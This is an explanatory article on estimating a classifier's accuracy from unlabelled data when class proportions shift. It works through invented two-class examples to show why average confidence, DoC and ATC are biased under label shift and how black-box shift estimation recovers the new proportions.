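# Estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when class proportions change

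## What is being estimated, and what counts as a shift in class proportions?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as X-ray images, into a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that it sorts correctly. Developers measure accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of training, and the result carries over to new inputs only if they resemble those examples, which they often do not. One common difference is in the class proportions, meaning the share of cases that truly belong to each class. For example, a disease may spread, or a hospital may admit sicker patients than the one that supplied the training data. Labelling the new cases would show how accurate the classifier now is, but labelling is slow and expensive, and in medicine it may require a biopsy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled new inputs and the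 old labelled data.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the patients must differ, and the clinic wants to know how common pneumonia now is and whether the model is still accurate. Lipton and his co-authors suspect that the real rate is above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to predict "no pneumonia" in doubtful cases. The model can have wrongly flagged at most about 0.1% of healthy patients in August, so false alarms explain very little of January's 5%. If it also misses three cases in ten, the true rate is about 7%. This reasoning assumes that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both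 months.

Developers also create such differences. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, write that developers typically train systems for detecting rare disease on artificially balanced datasets, which do not match the proportions in the clinic. Their contest concerned early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The public training set had 158 cancerous or pre-cancerous images among 3,095, about one in twenty. For scoring, the organisers resampled the hidden test images to 100 normal images for each abnormal one, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance.

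### The task

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a fixed classifier's accuracy on the target, the distribution on which it is now used. They use unlabelled inputs from the target and labelled, previously unseen validation examples from the source, the distribution that supplied the training data. They stress that they do not try to improve the classifier or adapt it to the target.

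That number can help users decide whether to deploy a classifier. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe a skin-lesion classifier whose users must decide whether it is fit for use at a new site when they have only unlabelled images from there. They also point out that accuracy can mean little when one class dominates. A pneumonia model that never flags anyone would be 99.9% accurate in the August clinic, and 95% accurate in a clinic where one patient in twenty is ill. Li and colleagues therefore estimate other measures too, such as the share of ill patients that a model finds. Plain accuracy is still the usual quantity in work on this problem. The main difficulty is that it can change with the class proportions even when the model behaves the same way, as it does here by almost five percentage points.

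### The terms, in one example

An invented classifier with two classes, A and B, illustrates the terms. Its figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. In the source, A and B are equally common. The classifier labels 1,000 source cases as follows.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Truly B | 150 | 350 | 500 |

This table is a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each predicted label. Class recall is the share of a true class that the classifier labels correctly, which is 475/500 = 0.95 for A and 350/500 = 0.70 for B. Medical writers call the recall of the diseased class sensitivity and the recall of the healthy class specificity. The classifier's accuracy is (475 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.825.

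Most modern classifiers produce more than a label. For each input a neural network computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With scores z_A and z_B, the softmax output for A is

e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

Scores of 1.15 for A and 0 for B give outputs of about 0.76 for A and 0.24 for B. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, here A, and its confidence is that output, 0.76. A real network's confidence would take many values, but to keep the arithmetic short, the classifier in this example always has confidence 0.76 when it predicts A and 0.933 when it predicts B.

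Calibration is agreement between such stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The table shows that the example's classifier is calibrated on the source. Of the 625 cases it labels A, 475 are correct (0.76), and of the 375 it labels B, 350 are correct (0.933). A calibrated classifier can be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low. Calibration in this sense also doesn't require the right probability for every input. For example, the 625 cases labelled A may include easy and hard ones whose probabilities of being A average 0.76. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines a stricter version, complete calibration, in which the output for every class equals the true probability of that class given the exact input.

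Average confidence is the mean confidence over a dataset, and many estimators start by reading it as an accuracy. On the source the reading is right:

0.625 × 0.76 + 0.375 × 0.933 = 0.475 + 0.350 = 0.825.

The match follows from calibration, since each confidence level equals the share of correct labels at that level. Li and colleagues note that the raw softmax outputs of modern networks are usually too high to be calibrated, so practitioners first adjust them on labelled validation data. The example assumes this adjustment has already been made. But calibration is relative to a particular distribution, and Moreo (2025) observes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to be calibrated on another.

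### Label shift and covariate shift

Write x for an input, y for its true class and ŷ for the label that the classifier assigns. Let p stand for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. Label shift, which some authors call prior probability shift or prevalence shift, means that

p(y) ≠ q(y), while p(x|y) = q(x|y).

The assumption is that the classes occur in new proportions, but the inputs within each class are distributed as before. It suits cases where the class causes the input, as pneumonia causes coughing. In an epidemic, more patients have pneumonia, but each of them is about as likely to cough as a pneumonia patient was before the epidemic. The probability of each class given the input does change, so a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia.

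Covariate shift reverses the roles:

p(x) ≠ q(x), while p(y|x) = q(y|x).

The mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. This assumption suits cases where the input determines the label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, contrast two labels for a photograph of a skin lesion. A biopsy result records whether the patient has melanoma, which is a cause of how the lesion looks. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" is a consequence of how it looks. Their test is to imagine that someone edits the image before it is labelled. The edit might change the dermatologist's verdict but would not change the biopsy result. The two tasks can use identical images, so the images alone can't show which assumption is reasonable. Castro and colleagues admit that the test doesn't settle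 some cases, such as labels from a radiologist's report that also drew on blood tests.

Label shift means that the class proportions changed while the distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same. Class proportions can also change under pure covariate shift. For example, if a clinic starts to see older patients with worse-looking lesions, the dermatologist will write "malignant" more often. Researchers do not always agree on which name fits. Moreo discusses a method by Chen and Su for classifiers trained on nearly balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. Chen and Su describe this as covariate shift, but Moreo thinks label shift describes it better because only the class proportions have changed. His reading seems right whenever the imbalance comes from selecting cases by their label, since such selection does not change the distribution of inputs within each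 class, whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs.

Real data seldom fit either definition exactly. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, took models built on data from 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 children in Düsseldorf. The proportion with appendicitis rose from 57.2% in Regensburg to 76.2% in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf children were also younger, and the appendix was visible on ultrasound in only 24.3% of them, compared with 64.5% in Regensburg. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random child with appendicitis above a random child without it. That chance doesn't depend on class proportions, because it compares one child from each class, so under pure label shift it should have changed only through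 sampling noise. For their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, it fell from 0.96 to 0.85, so something within the classes had very probably changed too.

### Three targets and three distributions

Label shift has a consequence on which much of the later arithmetic rests. The classifier's label depends on the input alone. If the inputs within a class are distributed as before, then so are the labels that the classifier gives to that class:

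q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

Lipton and colleagues prove this in two lines. It means that class recalls measured on the source remain valid on the target. The target accuracy is then the average of the source recalls, weighted by the target's class proportions. For the example, if q_B is the share of B in the target,

accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − q_B) + 0.70 × q_B.

Even someone who knows nothing about q_B can conclude that the accuracy lies between 0.70 and 0.95, provided that label shift holds.

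We compare the estimators on three targets. Class B makes up 80% of cases in target 1 and 20% in target 2, and both are pure label shift. In target 3 the classes stay even, but the classifier now labels only half of B correctly because the inputs in that class have changed, as might happen when a disease takes a new form or a hospital buys a different scanner.

| | True share of B | Share labelled B | Recall of A | Recall of B | True accuracy |
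|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Target 1 | 0.80 | 0.570 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| Target 2 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.900 |
| Target 3 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

On a target, the user sees only the share labelled B and the classifier's confidence in each label, not the rest of the row.

Three distributions are easy to confuse here. The source class proportions, p(y), are known from the labelled data, which is half A and half B. The true target class proportions, q(y), are unknown. The predicted-label distribution, q(ŷ), is the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to each class, which anyone can count. This count can differ from q(y). In target 1 the classifier labels 57% of cases B when 80% are B, because it misses three in ten of them. In target 2 it labels 18% of cases B when 20% are B, which is close only because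 the B cases it misses and the A cases it wrongly labels B nearly cancel at that mix. Researchers in quantification, the study of how to estimate class proportions in unlabelled data, call this counting "classify and count", and Moreo describes it as biased under label shift. The 5% in the pneumonia clinic was a count of this kind.

The count is also wrong on the source, where it puts B at 37.5% instead of the true 50%. Evidence of a shift is therefore a change in the predicted-label distribution between source and target, not a gap between that distribution and p(y). Even such a change does not establish that the class proportions have changed. In Target 3, the share labelled B drops from 37.5% to 27.5%, as it would if B had become rarer, but the class proportions are unchanged. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, so each estimator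 has to assume something about which kind has occurred.

The accuracies in the table belong to the classifier as deployed. A user who learned the new proportions in target 1 could do better. The classifier labels 43% of cases A there, and more than half of those are truly B (24 of the 43 percentage points). Relabeling them all as B would raise accuracy from 75% to 80%, and the adapted classifier would then call every case B. An estimator should still return 0.750, the accuracy of the classifier in use.

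## Why does average confidence give the wrong accuracy when class proportions change?

On target 1, where B makes up 80% of cases, the example's classifier labels 43% of cases A with confidence 0.76 and 57% of cases B with confidence 0.933. Its average confidence is

0.43 × 0.76 + 0.57 × 0.933 = 0.859,

but its true accuracy is 0.750. On target 2, where B makes up 20% of cases, the same sum gives 0.791, and the true accuracy is 0.900. Both estimates are about 11 percentage points out, and both move the wrong way from the source accuracy of 0.825. Average confidence rises on target 1, where accuracy falls, and falls on target 2, where accuracy rises. Someone who used it as an alarm would relax on target 1 and worry on target 2.

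This happens because confidence depends on the label the classifier assigns, while the effect of new class proportions on accuracy depends on the recall of each true class. The classifier rarely labels an A case B, so its B labels are usually right and have high confidence. But it misses three in ten B cases. When B becomes more common, the classifier assigns more of these high-confidence B labels, which raises average confidence. It also misses more B cases, which lowers accuracy.

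### The gap within each class

For each true class y, let m(y) be the classifier's mean confidence on inputs of that class, r(y) its recall, and

g(y) = m(y) − r(y).

A positive g(y) means the classifier is overconfident on cases whose true class is y. In the example, mean confidence on class A is 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.933 = 0.769, and the recall of A is 0.95, so g(A) = −0.181. Mean confidence on class B is 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.933 = 0.881, and the recall of B is 0.70, so g(B) = +0.181.

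Under label shift each class keeps its source recall. It keeps its mean confidence too, since confidence, like the label, depends on the input alone, so g(y) is the same on the target. Average confidence there is the sum of q(y) m(y) over the classes, and accuracy is the sum of q(y) r(y). The bias of average confidence, meaning the estimate minus the truth, is therefore

bias = Σ q(y) g(y).

On the source, calibration makes average confidence equal to accuracy, so Σ p(y) g(y) = 0. Subtracting this zero gives

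bias = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) g(y).

For target 1, the bias is (0.2 − 0.5) × (−0.181) + (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.181 = 0.109. For target 2, the differences in class proportions have the opposite signs, so the bias is −0.109. The formula does not apply to target 3 because its change is not label shift. It would give a bias of zero there, but average confidence is 0.808 and true accuracy is 0.725.

Unequal recall makes accuracy depend on the class proportions, but it does not by itself cause the bias. The bias depends on g, and a classifier can have unequal recalls with no gap in either class. The table below shows two more invented classifiers, each with 500 source cases of each class. Both are calibrated on the source. For example, classifier I labels 150 cases A with confidence 0.6, and 90 of them are truly A.

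| Classifier | True class | Labelled correctly, confidence 1.0 | Labelled A, confidence 0.6 | Labelled B, confidence 0.9 | Recall | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | 370 | 90 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| I | B | 80 | 60 | 360 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| II | A | 375 | 75 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| II | B | 0 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Classifier I's mean confidence matches its recall in each class, so average confidence gives the right accuracy for every mix of A and B, even though the two recalls differ. Classifier II has equal recalls, so its accuracy is 0.90 for every mix, but its average confidence varies between 0.87 and 0.93 as the mix changes.

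### How large the bias can be

The total variation distance between two sets of class proportions is half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |q(y) − p(y)|.

It is the smallest share of cases that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. The classes that grow gain TV(p, q) between them, and the classes that shrink lose the same amount. In the worst case, all of that share moves from the class with the lowest g to the class with the highest, so

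|bias| ≤ TV(p, q) × (max g − min g).

With two classes, the bias equals the bound, which is 0.3 × 0.363 = 0.109 on targets 1 and 2. With many classes, the bias is usually smaller than the bound because some of the gains and losses cancel.

The distance can be large in practice. Li and colleagues list the diagnoses in eight collections of skin-lesion images. In HAM10000, their source collection, 67% of images show ordinary moles and 11% show melanoma. The figures are 34% and 23% in BCN, and 99% and 1% in VIE. Their counts give a total variation distance of about 0.36 between HAM10000 and BCN. If a classifier's g varied by 0.3 between diagnoses, its accuracy estimate could be off by up to 11 percentage points from the change in class proportions alone.

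A second bound doesn't require knowing the target's class proportions. Since the bias is an average of the g values weighted by q(y), it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the example, average confidence is at most 0.181 from the true accuracy under pure label shift. A developer can work out this range before deployment, because estimating g requires only labelled source data. For a rare class, though, the estimate may be based on only a few cases.

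By the formula, average confidence still gives the right accuracy after label shift if g is the same in every class. Calibration on the source then forces g to be zero everywhere, as in classifier I. With three or more classes, the effects of the changes in proportion can also cancel by chance, but a user has no reason to expect that and would need to know the new proportions to check it.

### Why calibration on the source does not carry over

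Since average confidence equals accuracy for a calibrated classifier, as Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, the classifier must be miscalibrated wherever average confidence is wrong. Bayes' rule shows how label shift causes this. On the target,

q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x).

Under label shift q(x|y) = p(x|y), which equals p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). Substituting this, and writing w(y) = q(y)/p(y) for the class weight, gives

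q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(k) p(k|x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. An input that might belong to either of two classes now has a different probability of belonging to each, unless the two class weights are equal. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, apply the same rule to the classifier's output in place of the input, which is what matters for calibration.

On target 1 the class weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for B. On the source, a case labelled A is truly A with probability 0.76. On target 1 the probability is

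0.4 × 0.76 / (0.4 × 0.76 + 1.6 × 0.24) = 0.442.

The classifier still reports 0.76 for these cases, because nothing about the classifier has changed.

| | Reported confidence | Correct on source | Correct on target 1 | Correct on target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases labelled A | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.442 | 0.927 |
| Cases labelled B | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.982 | 0.778 |

Complete calibration on the source would not help. The figures in the table would be the same even if every input labelled A had exactly a 0.76 chance of being A and every input labelled B had exactly a 0.933 chance of being B.

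Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays fixed, so a completely calibrated classifier's confidence on each input is still the true probability that the predicted label is correct, and its average confidence over the new inputs equals its new accuracy. Similarly, Moreo notes that averaging calibrated probabilities gives accurate estimates of class proportions under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give an example in which unlabelled inputs can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the curves are mixed in a new ratio in the target data. Either kind of shift could produce these inputs, but the classifier's error generally differs between the two. Average confidence depends only on the inputs, so it is the same in both cases, and for a completely calibrated classifier it equals the accuracy under covariate shift.

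Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a network. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Every confidence falls if T is above 1 and rises if T is below 1. Developers choose T on labelled source data, without taking the target into account. In the example, they would choose T = 1 because the classifier is already calibrated on that data.

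Even a temperature T chosen with knowledge of the target could not fix the calibration. On target 1, the confidence for label A should fall from 0.76 to 0.442 while the confidence for label B should rise from 0.933 to 0.982, but a single T moves both in the same direction. A two-class softmax also cannot produce a confidence of 0.442, because its largest output is never below 0.5. A temperature of about 1.75 would lower the average confidence to 0.750, but the confidences for A and B would be 0.66 and 0.82 instead of 0.442 and 0.982. Finding that temperature also requires the accuracy that the user is trying to estimate. Target 2 would need a temperature below 1. The right correction adds log w(y) to each class's score, which requires the class weights.

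LaSCal, an intermediate method by Popordanoska and colleagues, first estimates the class weights from unlabelled target data. It then uses them to estimate the calibration error on the target, and picks the temperature that minimizes this error. In their experiments with imbalanced source data and balanced targets, LaSCal matched or beat the other calibration methods they tried, including temperature scaling on the source. But it has only one temperature, so it could not correct both labels on target 1.

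### Other averages have the same bias

Two popular estimators adjust average confidence using labelled source data. Difference of confidences (DoC), from Guillory and colleagues, takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence from source to target. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold so that the share of source inputs with confidence above it equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target inputs with confidence above that threshold.

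Both can be written as the average over the target of a score computed separately for each input. For DoC the score is the confidence minus a constant, and for ATC it is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. The derivation of the bias never used the fact that the score was a softmax output. It needed only a score that depends on the input alone and whose source average equals the source accuracy, and both methods ensure this by construction. Their bias under label shift is therefore Σ (q(y) − p(y)) g(y) again, with g(y) now the mean score in class y minus the recall of y. (Average confidence is also one minus a transport distance, which is where optimal-transport estimators begin.)

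In the example, DoC gives the same estimates as average confidence, 0.859 on target 1 and 0.791 on target 2, because mean confidence on the source already equals accuracy. ATC needs a threshold with 82.5% of source cases above it, but no threshold between the two confidence values achieves this exactly. If ATC instead counts all cases labelled B and a random 72% of those labelled A as above the threshold, it gives 0.880 on target 1 and 0.770 on target 2, slightly worse than average confidence.

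DoC has two versions. Guillory and colleagues call the plain subtraction DoC-Feat, and later comparisons such as *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) use it under the name DoC. The other version fits a regression from the drop in confidence to the drop in accuracy, using labelled datasets that have already shifted. Guillory and colleagues fitted it on artificially altered photographs and report that it cut the estimation error by 46% on difficult natural shifts, such as from photographs to artistic renditions. Those shifts change how the objects look, so the result is little evidence of how well the regression handles changes in class proportions. But a developer could fit the regression on source data resampled to many different mixes of A and B. The fitted regression would then predict that accuracy falls by about 2.2 points for each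 point that average confidence rises, which is correct on both targets. This method is exact only with two classes, because with more, two mixes can have the same average confidence but different accuracies.

Some estimators also use how the predictions spread over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) argues that a good model's predictions should be confident and dispersed. One of its measures of dispersity is the entropy of the average softmax output, which is higher when that average is more even across classes. The bias formula does not cover this measure, because it isn't an average of separate scores, but the measure still doesn't help in the example. The average softmax output is 0.365 for A and 0.635 for B on target 1, and the reverse on target 2, so the entropy is the same on both targets even though their accuracies differ by 15 points.

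### Gaps measured in trained networks

Neural networks trained on imbalanced data show large gaps between confidence and accuracy for individual predicted classes. In *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first removed training images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Temperature scaling brought average confidence close to overall accuracy, but the network remained overconfident when it predicted a common class and underconfident when it predicted a rare one.

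These gaps are for predicted labels, whereas g is for true classes, and the two can have opposite signs. Li et al. explain that such a network often mistakes rare classes for common ones but seldom does the reverse. When it predicts a rare class, it is therefore usually right, and its confidence can be too low. On images that truly belong to a rare class, its average confidence is too high because it gets many of them wrong, often confidently labeling them as a common class. Class B in the example also has reliable labels and poor recall.

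A test in the same group's 2026 study comes close to measuring g directly. Li and colleagues applied 95 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images and estimated the network's accuracy on each corrupted set. They did this once with all ten classes and once with only the two rarest. The table below gives the average absolute errors in percentage points. For the last column, they fitted a separate temperature, offset or threshold for each predicted label.

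| Estimator | All ten classes | Two rarest classes | Two rarest, fitted per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, raw | 32.6 | 57.0 | – |
| Average confidence, temperature-scaled | 6.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| DoC | 11.7 | 36.1 | 34.1 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 23.1 | 15.7 |

When a target contains only two classes, the bias is the average of their g values. So after temperature scaling, this network's confidence differed from its recall by about 29 points on images from the two rarest classes. The study reports the size of the errors but not their direction, though with recall this poor they are almost certainly overestimates. The images are also corrupted, so this is not pure label shift, and corruption may reduce recall more on rare classes. But the corruptions are the same in both columns, and the error was only 6.5 points with all ten classes.

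Li and colleagues recommend the per-label fitting partly because they expect it to be robust to changes in class proportions. It lowered the errors, but only slightly for temperature scaling and DoC, and the bias formula explains why. Fitting per label makes confidence match accuracy among the source cases that receive each label. The example's classifier already has this property, but its average confidence still differs from its accuracy by 11 points on both targets.

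## How does black-box shift estimation recover the new class proportions?

Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, recovers the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) from the classifier's predicted labels. It is called "black-box" because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

### The linear system

The share of target cases that receive label i is a sum over the true classes j:

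q(ŷ = i) = Σ q(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j).

Under label shift, the classifier labels each class on the target as it did on the source, so p(ŷ = i | y = j) can replace the first factor. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y = j) then gives

q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j).

There is one equation per label and one unknown weight per class. In matrix form the system is μ = Cw, where μ is the predicted-label distribution on the target and w lists the class weights. C is the source confusion matrix with every count divided by the total number of cases, and with a row for each label and a column for each true class. For target 1, the two equations are

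0.475 w_A + 0.150 w_B = 0.43

0.025 w_A + 0.350 w_B = 0.57.

The solution is w_A = 0.4 and w_B = 1.6. Multiplying each weight by the source proportion of one half gives the correct new proportions, 20% A and 80% B.

With two classes there is a shortcut. The classifier labels 5% of A cases and 70% of B cases as B, so the share labelled B is 0.05 + 0.65 q_B. Rearranging gives

q_B = (share labelled B − 0.05) / 0.65.

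The classifier labels 57% of the cases in Target 1 as B, so q_B = 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80. It labels 18% of the cases in Target 2 as B, so q_B = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20. The same formula gives the 7% in the pneumonia example.

### The procedure

In practice, both C and μ are estimates from samples. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source cases that played no part in its training, and compute the confusion matrix.
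2. Run the same classifier on the unlabelled target cases, and record the share that receives each label.
3. Check that the matrix is safely invertible. If it is too close to singular, Lipton and colleagues set every weight to 1, which amounts to assuming no shift.
4. Solve the system for the weights.
5. Clip any negative weights to zero.
6. Multiply each weight by its class's source proportion, and divide by the total so that the proportions add up to one.

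Lipton and colleagues suggest that with plenty of data one might skip the separate sample in step 1 and reuse the training cases, though this would introduce a small bias that they cannot quantify. This seems risky for a large neural network, which can label its training cases almost perfectly. The matrix would then show almost no errors, and the method would leave the raw count of predicted labels almost uncorrected.

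Their algorithm omits step 6 because they use the weights to retrain the classifier, not to report proportions. The estimated proportions add up to one before clipping. If three classes come out at 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1, clipping −0.1 to 0 raises the total to 1.1, and dividing each proportion by 1.1 gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.

Clipping also biases the estimates. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply BBSE to small batches of unlabelled data that arrive over time, such as signals from sensors that monitor wild animals. If one species has left the area, noise will push its estimated share above zero in some batches and below zero in others. Clipping removes only the errors below zero, so the average over many batches will be too high. Bai and colleagues therefore keep the negative values, although this makes their optimisation problem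 harder.

### Hard and soft confusion matrices

The matrix above is a hard confusion matrix, which counts each case under the label with the largest softmax output. A soft confusion matrix uses the outputs themselves. Its entries average the output for each label over the cases of each true class, and μ becomes the average output on the target. In the example, the average output for B is 0.275 on A cases, 0.725 on B cases and 0.635 on target 1, so

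q_B = (0.635 − 0.275) / (0.725 − 0.275) = 0.80.

The two versions agree exactly here because the example's classifier has only two possible outputs. A real network might label one case B with confidence 0.51 and another with confidence 0.99, and the hard matrix counts both the same way. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, argue that this loss of information is why BBSE has larger errors than maximum-likelihood estimators, which expectation-maximisation can compute. When they gave a maximum-likelihood estimator only the hard labels, its errors were about as large as BBSE's.

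### An older method for counting

The two-class formula is much older than BBSE. Buck and Gart published a version in epidemiology in 1966, in work that compared a screening test with a reference test. Lipton and colleagues write that they learned of it only after submitting their paper. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, studied the same problem in machine learning, where he wanted to estimate how many cases are positive rather than identify them. Researchers in quantification call the formula adjusted classify and count, and Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, identifies BBSE with hard labels as this method. The version with average outputs is called probabilistic adjusted count, which Tasche credits to Bella and colleagues.

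Forman suggested moving the classifier's cut-off to make the denominator, 0.65 in the example, as large as possible. Tasche shows that, if the classifier's probabilities are correct, the best cut-off for a class is its source proportion. For a disease that affects 5% of source patients, this means counting every patient whose probability of disease is above 5%. This rule would flag too many healthy patients to be useful for diagnosis, but the formula subtracts the expected false alarms. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the rule, and Tasche cites recent comparisons in which it did relatively well, often better than expectation-maximisation.

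Some researchers have argued that a classifier trained specially for counting needs no adjustment. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, finds that this can work if the target proportions are close to the source proportions, which limits its use. In our example, a classifier that labels 83% of each class correctly would label half of the source cases B. On target 1 it would label about 70% of cases B, though the true share is 80%.

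### What the classifier must be able to do

BBSE doesn't require an accurate classifier, because it measures the classifier's errors and corrects for them. Suppose a programming mistake swapped the example's two labels. Accuracy on the source would fall to 17.5%, but the estimate would be the same. The classifier would label 95% of A cases and 30% of B cases as B, so it would label 43% of the cases in target 1 as B. The formula gives (0.43 − 0.95) / (0.30 − 0.95) = 0.80. Calibration doesn't matter either. The hard version ignores confidence, and the soft version needs only the average outputs for each class, even if those outputs aren't accurate probabilities.

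The confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier must assign label B at different rates to A cases and B cases. A pneumonia model that never flags anyone gives the same predictions whatever the true rate of pneumonia, so BBSE cannot recover that rate from them. Every class in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no source examples for estimating how the classifier labels it.

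With more classes, the matrix may not be invertible even when the classifier assigns each label more often to its own class than to any other class. Lipton and colleagues call this the typical case and say that the matrix is invertible in it. As a counterexample, take four classes arranged in a circle, and suppose that the classifier labels 40% of each class correctly, 20% as the next class, 10% as the opposite class and 30% as the previous one. Each label then goes most often to its own class. Yet if the target consists of equal numbers from all four classes, or only of the first and third in equal numbers, each label makes up 25% of the predictions. No method could distinguish these two targets using only the predicted labels. The matrix is always invertible if the recall for every class is above one half.

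### How large the error can be

Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights ŵ. For n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and k classes, they show that

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where c is a constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰, which is practically certain for samples of ordinary size, provided that n is greater than 80 log(n) / σ².

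The error bound depends on σ, the smallest singular value of C. (The theorem has "eigenvalue", but the proof uses the singular value.) C can shrink a vector of length one to length σ but no shorter, so inverting C can multiply an error in the predicted-label shares by as much as 1/σ. In the example, σ is about 0.31, so the error can grow by a factor of up to about 3.2. If σ halves, the bound on the squared error becomes four times as large, and it takes roughly four times as much data to compensate.

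The bound is too loose to estimate the actual error. With 5,000 labelled source cases of each class and 10,000 target cases, the constants in the proof allow an error of 1.9 in the weights for target 1, though the weights are only 0.4 and 1.6. The usual formulas for sampling error give a typical error of about 0.03. Meeting the condition on n would take about 7,400 labelled cases, even for this easy two-class problem.

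The bound is more useful for comparing classifiers. Developers can estimate σ from labelled source data alone, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ. The table below compares the example's classifier with two weaker ones on 1,000 target cases, 80% of which are truly B. The comparison assumes that the source rates are known exactly.

| Classifier | A cases labelled B | B cases labelled B | σ | Standard error of estimated share of B |
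|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| Weakest | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.158 |

For all three classifiers, the share labelled B has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The formula divides this error by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.65 for the first classifier but only 0.10 for the last. An estimate from the last classifier could easily be anywhere from 50% to 110%, and the classifier would need about 43,000 target cases to give an estimate as precise as the first's.

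The source rates are also noisy, and this can be worse because it affects the denominator. If developers measured the weakest classifier on 100 labelled cases of each class, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.07. In somewhat fewer than one in ten such samples, the measured difference would be zero or negative, and the estimate would be undefined or move in the wrong direction. More target data would not help. Even for the example's classifier, measuring the rates on 500 cases of each class adds about as much error on target 1 as counting labels on 1,000 target cases.

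### Signs of failure

In the example, the formula gives an impossible estimate when the share of target cases labelled B is above 70% or below 5%. If 75% were labelled B, it would put the share of B at 108%. Under label shift this can happen only by chance, since even a target made up entirely of B cases should have 70% labelled B. For 1,000 such cases, 75% would be more than three standard errors too high if the 70% were exact, but only about two if the 70% were estimated from 500 labelled cases. A user should therefore consider the sampling error in both samples before concluding that something within the classes has changed.

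An estimate between 0 and 1 is weak evidence that the method has worked. In target 3, where the classes are still evenly split but the recall of B has fallen, 27.5% of cases are labelled B. BBSE estimates the share of B as (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.346, but the true share is 0.50. The calculation gives no sign of the error, because an invertible system always has an exact solution. Detecting this kind of failure requires tests that use more than the predicted labels.

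A different problem arises when a class is rare in the training data. The classifier may never predict it, which leaves a row of zeros in the hard matrix and makes the matrix singular. Lipton and colleagues suggest using a soft matrix, since the classifier's average output for a rare class can still be higher on cases of that class than on others. Another suggestion is to use a pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest weight vector among those that fit the equations equally well, though the true weight vector may not be the shortest.

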